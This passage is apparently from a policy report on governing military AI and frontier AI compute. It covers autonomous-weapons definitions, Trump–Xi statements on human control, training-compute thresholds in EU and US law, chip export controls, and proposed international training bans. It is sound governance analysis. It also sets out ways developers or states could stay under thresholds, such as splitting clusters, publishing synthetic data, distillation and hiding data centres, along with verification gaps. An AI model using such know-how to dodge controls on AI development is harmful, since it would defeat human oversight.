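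A zone can also make it unclear whether the exception applies. If the operator has been watching four radars of one battery and draws a tight box around them, he could claim to have determined a specific group of targets. An hour later, one radar may have left and a civilian lorry with a similar outline may have parked there. Ireland called the exception a loophole because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", so that a person would have to choose each target rather than just the group. The chair's recorded understanding does exclude the easiest abuse, because a munition remains covered if people set only a class of targets, such as all radars in the zone, and the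 munition chooses among them.

These verdicts have different consequences, which makes the three approaches look further apart than they are. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must usually approve them before development and again before use in the field. The UN elements would restrict the munition without banning it. China's list identifies weapons to ban, so a government that wants to keep its choice of weapons has reason to define them narrowly. China could join the consensus on a much broader characterization in September because meeting that characterization does not in itself make a weapon illegal. The disagreement is likely to return once states have to decide which of the covered weapons to ban.

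### The leaders' statements of 2024 and 2026

Presidents can avoid such drafting disputes by making a short political commitment. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement covers one decision, which both leaders had their own reasons to keep under human control. It is less clear how the statement applies to the advice a leader receives. If software reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, a president with ten minutes to respond still makes the decision but may have little control over it.

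The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader and much less well documented. It is known chiefly from a television interview that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it in three ways, using "SI", for super intelligence, as the administration's term for AI:

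- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version applies to every military decision, the second only to major actions, and the third only to the start of a major operation. A general who orders an offensive and leaves every later choice to software would satisfy the third version but break the first.

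The Chinese account supports only part of this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent described an agreement, but in this account Xi makes a proposal and does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout did record a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI.

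VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Bessent travelled with Trump and may well have reported the conversation accurately. China's position that weapons should stay under human control makes his account more plausible. But in 2024 each government published the same commitment, while in 2026 only one official has described the understanding, in three differing versions.

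### What "major" and "autonomous" leave open

Destroying one radar is probably not a major military action. If an army sends 300 loitering munitions into a province and each chooses its own target, every strike is small, but together they could destroy the province's air defences. Bessent's account includes no rule for whether to count the strikes separately or together. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions settled that question for group explosions. It is also unclear whether "major" covers cyberattacks on power grids, or ship defences that fire automatically because missiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot.

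The two governments have published incompatible definitions of "autonomous". The supervised munition is autonomous under the American directive, so a promise to keep autonomous systems out of major actions would bar it from a large offensive. It would not count as autonomous under China's 2018 description, because a person sets its task and can stop it. Trump and Xi could therefore have agreed to the same sentence while accepting quite different limits. Nobody has published evidence that either had his government's definition in mind.

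Bessent's word "involved" is even weaker. It could mean approving each attack, watching a screen with the power to stop one, or choosing the attack zone the day before. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless limits define which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The two governments might define such limits in their planned dialogue on AI. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent listed human control among the dialogue's topics.

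### What outsiders could verify

A munition that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not. The difference may be a software setting that an army could change shortly before an attack. Satellite images can show how many launchers a state has, but not who chose a target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that even after an attack, public information often does not establish how far people were involved. For now, compliance depends mainly on each state's own legal reviews of new weapons, and Mako notes that China and the other major powers disclose little about theirs.

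A weapon could log each command with the time and the operator's identity, which would help investigators examine a suspected breach. But a government could alter the log or refuse to hand it over, and Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. The draft's provision on traceability might have given investigators a basis for requesting such information, but the final version no longer mentions traceability.

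The ICRC has proposed rules that depend more on visible facts. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An investigator at the site of an attack could often tell a radar from a bus. But to prove a violation, the investigator would also have to show that the weapon, not an operator, had selected the target.

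States could test the recall link more easily. An army could invite foreign observers to watch a munition turn back on command. The 1997 missile-defence agreements similarly relied on performance in tests. The observers would learn that the link works, but not whether an operator will be monitoring the munition during a war.

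## Training-compute thresholds in existing law

Laws on general-purpose AI models can set thresholds using a number, but negotiators on autonomous weapons have no comparable measure. A company trains such a model by adjusting billions of values, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers in the European Union, the US federal government, California and New York have used it as a proxy for dangerous capability.

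### Why lawmakers count computation

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins because it has to reserve the chips and money first. It can properly test the model's capabilities only once the model exists. A compute threshold can therefore alert a regulator months before anyone knows what the model can do.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments find compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict access to the chips. Compute is also quantifiable, so a law can set a limit on it.

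According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP then cost tens of millions of euros. A threshold at that level therefore spares universities and most small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator has few cases to handle.

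Training compute has also roughly tracked capability. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that language models' prediction errors fell smoothly as developers used more parameters, data and compute. Models trained with more compute have generally done better on other tasks too, with many exceptions. Because the improvement is smooth, it does not show where a threshold should go, so lawmakers had to pick a number, much as Nixon's negotiators picked 150 kilotons as the limit for underground nuclear tests.

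### Estimating a model's training compute

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, each parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to correct it. So if *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, training compute is roughly

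C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American figure of 10²⁶.

The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them for each token, and only that fraction should go into the calculation. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. Someone who knew only its total size would calculate 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

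A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If 16,000 H100s averaged 40 per cent of that speed, they would need about 66 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

Utilisation is the hardest of these figures to know in advance, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, estimates that training the larger model took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, based on utilisation rates measured while training the smaller one. That is 2.2 times the estimate produced by assuming 30 per cent utilisation throughout. Both figures are far below the EU's threshold, but for a model close to it, the assumed utilisation could determine which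 side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. The 30 per cent margin is close to the accuracy the Reagan administration wanted for measuring nuclear tests, but there the other side took the measurement, whereas AI regulators rely on developers' own figures. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check those figures.

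### Four laws and their thresholds

| Law | Threshold | What happens above it | Who can change the number | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Developer reports to the federal government | Secretary of commerce | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", with safety duties | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
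| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer publishes safety information and reports incidents | State legislature | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California | State legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the secretary of commerce to define which models companies had to report. Until the secretary did so, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above the threshold had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government, but they did not need permission to train.

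The order also covered large computing clusters, defined by default as machines connected by fast networking with a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

The order's default threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP remained in use after the order was revoked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which appeared six months after the revocation, describes it as a standard for additional scrutiny, and California and New York then wrote it into their own laws. The states could have chosen another figure, but developers already knew this one, which had begun as a placeholder and become a focal point in Schelling's sense.

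Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as it stood in July 2026, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer then has to test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

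A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the 2025 guidelines, it should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. It can use test results or forecasts to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and meet its duties while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid classification by citing its safety measures. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

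The guidelines also set a lower threshold. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose, and so subject to duties on documentation and copyright, if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The facts about a particular model can override this threshold too. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile one can be general-purpose below 10²³. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

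The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can block it. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, listed a review among the Commission's priorities. In April 2026,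 however, the Commission had still not committed to an update, and the July text kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report about it on release and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

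New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident under the act. Both states include a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their definition of a frontier model. Neither law allows a developer to rebut the classification of a model above that threshold, or the state to designate a dangerous model below it.

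### What goes into the total

The formula 6 × P × D covers a single training run, from raw text to a trained model. Developers now do much more before release, so the total compute depends on which of those steps they have to count.

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, for example to make a model follow instructions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute thresholds. SB 53 counts it, as do the AI Act's recitals, which explain the Act's provisions.

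*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gave two reasons for leaving out fine-tuning compute: it was usually small compared with the compute used in the original training, and it was impractical to measure because many companies might fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Swift, a small robotics model, was already an exception to the first, since its fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its original training.

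The European Commission treats outside companies differently from a model's original developer. Everything the original developer adds counts towards the same model. An outside company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵. An outside company could therefore use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify that model and stay below the limit, although a new model trained with the same amount would be above the EU's threshold. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it expects to revisit the rule as modifications grow.

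#### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well. The discarded attempts use compute too. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of attempts, then trains it on the best trillion. For each token, writing takes about two operations per parameter and training takes about six, so the attempts use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the training uses 2.4 × 10²⁴. Counting only the training gives about a quarter of the EU's threshold, but counting the attempts as well gives 1.04 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold even without the model's original training.

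Under the Commission's guidelines, developers who generate private synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model, are to count the compute used to generate all of it, including what they discard. If a model produces 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, all 100 count. The guidelines do not specifically mention attempts in reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning applies, since developers are to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They may leave out compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts, as well as compute used in failed experiments that only taught their researchers something.

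The compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if anyone can access the data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate a dataset, publish it, then train on it and argue that this compute no longer belongs in the total.

These stages are becoming too large to ignore. In the larger *Thomson* model, continued training on text and one stage of reinforcement learning used 85 per cent of the compute. The project further trained an existing kind of model, so its proportions may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

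#### Distillation

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a large "parent" model. The student can acquire much of the parent's ability for a fraction of the compute. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter parent generates 5 trillion tokens and a 30-billion-parameter student is trained on them. Generating the data takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 9 × 10²³, for a total of 4.9 × 10²⁴, about half the EU's threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent does not count under the guidelines.

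New York's legislature tried to close this gap with a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself used more than $5 million worth of compute. The EU relies instead on the Commission's power to designate a capable student model as posing systemic risk.

The EU's approach to counting has a reasonable argument in its favor. Thousands of small models learn partly from the output of large ones, and if each small model's total included the compute used to train the large one, the threshold would no longer separate the largest projects from the rest. But under the EU's approach, regulators need another way to detect small models that have learned dangerous abilities from large ones.

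#### Computation at the time of use

Many models now improve their answers by working through a problem at length, or by producing several answers and choosing among them. A training-compute threshold does not count the compute this takes, because it is used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found none that imposed a duty based on the compute used when a model is run.

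The compute a model uses to answer questions would be hard to add to the same total as its training compute. A developer can estimate a training run in advance, but the compute used for answers depends on customers and keeps growing while the model is in service. A popular model that writes shopping lists could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without being dangerous. Compute per task might be a better measure, but no law has set a limit of that kind.

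### Chips built to fit the limits

American export controls on AI chips show how companies respond when whether they can sell a product depends on a numerical limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first set performance limits for exports to China in October 2022.

A chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, which gave it a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

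Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, the H800. These chips were somewhat worse for training very large models, because that requires thousands of chips working together, but better software could make up part of the difference.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-transfer test, so slower connections no longer exempted a chip from the controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the agency instead used performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, and a score of 1,600 was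 enough if the chip was sufficiently dense. The second test stopped manufacturers from dividing one powerful chip into several small ones. BIS also created a "gray zone" below these limits for chips whose sellers had to notify it first.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which the grey zone began for chips of its density. It was much slower than the H100 at training, but it had fast memory, which the limits did not measure and which matters a great deal when a model answers questions. In April 2025 the US government required an export licence for it anyway. Nine months later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

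A company that stays below a published limit is obeying it, even if chips like these look like evasion. The limits also left Chinese buyers with worse chips than they would have had otherwise. But BIS wanted to restrict the training of powerful models, while its rules restricted particular features of a chip, so Nvidia could give up the restricted feature and keep others that its customers valued.

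Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on data centres in other countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a company from China or another restricted country with a combined processing score of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.

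That is close to the EU's threshold when converted into training compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year of 16-bit training. With 8-bit values, each chip could work twice as fast and the yearly total would nearly double. The chip's processing score would stay the same because the score accounts for the number of bits, whereas the EU counts operations equally whatever their precision.

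BIS anticipated some ways around the new limit. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit applies across linked data centres, including sites that share work over a network. It also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for a restricted company. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows the use is prohibited. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered recipients that report every month.

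The definition of a link will probably cause disputes. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s from each of three separate data centres has twice the limit in total, but each site is below it. If the sites train one model together, they are linked. If each trains a different part and the company combines the results later, it is less obvious whether they are linked.

China's commerce ministry objected strongly and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. One government made the rule, and China had no part in setting the number or the counting rules.

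### An outdated number or a useful first filter

Critics of the compute thresholds mostly object that they are fixed. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train the largest models doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, as some researchers recommend, would postpone the problem by less than two years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to exceed 10²⁵ within months.

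This is particularly awkward for the EU because its compute threshold stays fixed while the criterion behind it changes. The Commission accepts that "high-impact" refers to whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have been among the most advanced in 2024 but far behind them in 2026. Its developer can try to rebut the presumption, but if dozens of developers do so, the Commission will have to assess each model individually, which is the work the threshold was supposed to reduce.

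Missing a capable model is the more dangerous error. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training, and distillation and longer reasoning at the time of use reduce the training needed further. A threshold can then become too strict for ordinary large models and too lax for efficient ones. Raising it would exempt more ordinary models, but also more of the efficient ones it should cover.

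Defenders reply that compute was only meant to select models for closer scrutiny. The Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports it as a primary trigger but recommends that regulators also consider other factors and be able to revise the thresholds quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests using a threshold to prompt an audit before training starts. Tests could then determine how capable the model is, although governments also disagree about the tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that some proposed treaties would go further and prohibit training above a set amount of compute.

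The defence is persuasive for models above the threshold. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing, with little effect on the public. The defence is weaker for models below the threshold, since a filter is useful only if somebody also examines a sample of the models it lets through. The EU can do this because independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model, which the Commission can then designate. How well that works depends on whether the scientists hear about the model in time.

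California and New York have no such power. They define a frontier model by a threshold ten times as high, which keeps the number of regulated developers small. Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP does not have to publish a safety report on it, even if the model performs as well as a rival's that took twice the compute.

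## An interim compute limit between states

The compute thresholds in European and American law mostly determine which developers have to test their models and report on them. Several groups of researchers want states to go further and ban training above a set number of FLOP. No government has accepted such a ban, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Four proposed limits

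*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal mainly with verification and don't specify a compute limit. Of the limits in the other four, the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU only adds safety duties. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP.

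| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval or monitoring above | Processing speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitoring above 1.6 × 10¹⁶, or 16 H100 chips |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁷, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁸, ban above 10²⁰ |

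The two lower bans would stop companies from training models as large as some they already sell. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft reports that by 2025 developors had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. The higher bans may now be close to the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, that rate gives 10²⁶ in the summer of 2024 and 10²⁷ in early 2026. These figures are extrapolated because companies rarely publish the real ones. If they are roughly right, a ban at 10²⁷ would keep the largest training runs at about their current size, while one at 10²⁴ would cut them a thousandfold.

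### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal as fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a model for that ability, the draft presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A prosecutor or inspector would therefore have to prove only how much compute was used, measured in FLOP.

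Developers could train models with up to 10²² FLOP without oversight. Above that, they would have to report each run in advance and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

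A separate ban, at 10²³, applies to post-training, which means further training after a model's initial training. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could prevent large modifications to these models, though not their use.

The reasons for the figures are partly practical. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size costs around a million dollars and is slightly smaller than the runs that produced DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), which were near the frontier in 2025. MIRI judged that such models were not yet dangerous in the sense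 it cared about, but wanted a margin below them because algorithms would improve before any agreement took effect.

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but researchers cannot reliably infer from a given error what the model will be able to do, and forecasts of the error assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls its threshold a gamble and argues for a low one because of this uncertainty, just as a driver in fog should brake if there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

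Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests as a precedent for using a number to avoid disputes about words. But that cap interfered little with what American weapons laboratories wanted to do, whereas the 10²⁴ compute limit would close down the main business of several large companies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they also cite, is a closer match because it made its parties scrap dozens of large warships, although those navies could count one another's battleships in harbour.

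### Objections to a low limit and a high one

A low limit sacrifices a great deal if the danger turns out to be far off. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, ending the American lead and imposing costs on industry. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the missing compute. Governments would therefore have to monitor researchers as well as chips, and critics fear that such powers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. They do not claim that the agreement is politically possible yet. They wrote that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development.

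The objection to a limit at 10²⁷ is that companies could keep training models as large as today's, which would become more capable as methods improved. MIRI argues that governments have to halt training before it produces a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control every use of that model. If models only slightly more capable than today's would be dangerous, a limit at 10²⁷ could fail even if every party obeyed it.

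A higher limit is easier to check. MIRI concedes that people are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴. Governments that do not share MIRI's view of the risk would also have to give up less under a higher limit. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP looks weak as a permanent safeguard, but rivals who disagree about the danger are more likely to adopt it than 10²⁴ as a temporary limit.

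### Why a fixed number ages

A kiloton released as much energy in 1990 as it had in 1974. A given amount of training compute, by contrast, produces a more capable model each year as developers improve their algorithms and data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes N₀ FLOP today will take

N = N₀ / rᵗ

after *t* years. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same capability will take 10²⁵ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, after two years. If it falls sixfold, it will take 10²⁵ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²³. A ban fixed at 10²⁵ would then permit runs with 36 times the compute the capability required.

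Estimates of *r* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, based on a study from 2024. MIRI uses three but says newer data suggest a much faster rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. The table applies three of these rates to the same capability. The last column shows how long it would be before 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could train a model with that capability in a year.

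| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until 16 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because researchers have to infer the rate from a few uneven comparisons. One method is to find a later model that matches an earlier one with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that if the later model appeared after only a month and used a fifth of the compute, careless use of the comparison could produce a rate of 5¹² a year, or about 244 million. The paper also measured how much capability rose at a fixed compute budget. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

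A compute limit might itself slow the efficiency gains that make it outdated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains in efficiency may come from the growth of training runs, because some innovations save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Training runs have grown every year, so these gains look like steady progress over time. If that is right, efficiency would improve more slowly once a limit stopped runs from growing. The paper's experiments were not exhaustive, and nobody has observed an industry under such a limit.

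Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. An agreement that lowered its compute limit by a fixed percentage each year would not account for such a jump.

Governments could respond by regularly lowering the compute threshold, restricting research on algorithms, or both. The EU has done neither, and Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for updating its threshold. The MIRI draft restricts research and lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. Such a change lasts 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Scher and colleagues present this double veto as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, but it would also let either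 government block a permanent reduction and so restore the outdated threshold.

### Verification and its present gaps

To verify any of these limits, inspectors would have to locate the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and check what they are all being used for. The MIRI draft would first require each country, within 120 days, to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections. Countries would then have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

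New chips are easier to track because few firms can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, and governments could halt production at any plant that refused inspection.

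At the declared sites, inspectors would need to distinguish training from the ordinary use of finished models. They could measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also limit the connections between chips, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. An operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun part of that work to see whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off.

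Current chips lack built-in controls secure enough to do this remotely. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state, so people would have to be at the sites until then. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would resist foreign inspectors in their own data centres, and the draft allows less intrusive methods there. The draft also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, but only with the consent of every member of the council that runs the agreement. The United States and China are the council's first members, so each could block an inspection of itself.

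Hidden sites are the largest gap. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, because they draw about 10 megawatts and need unusually large cooling equipment for their size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on that single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also think a state that tried hard to conceal a site could perhaps hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

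Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The next table uses an assumed chip speed of 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

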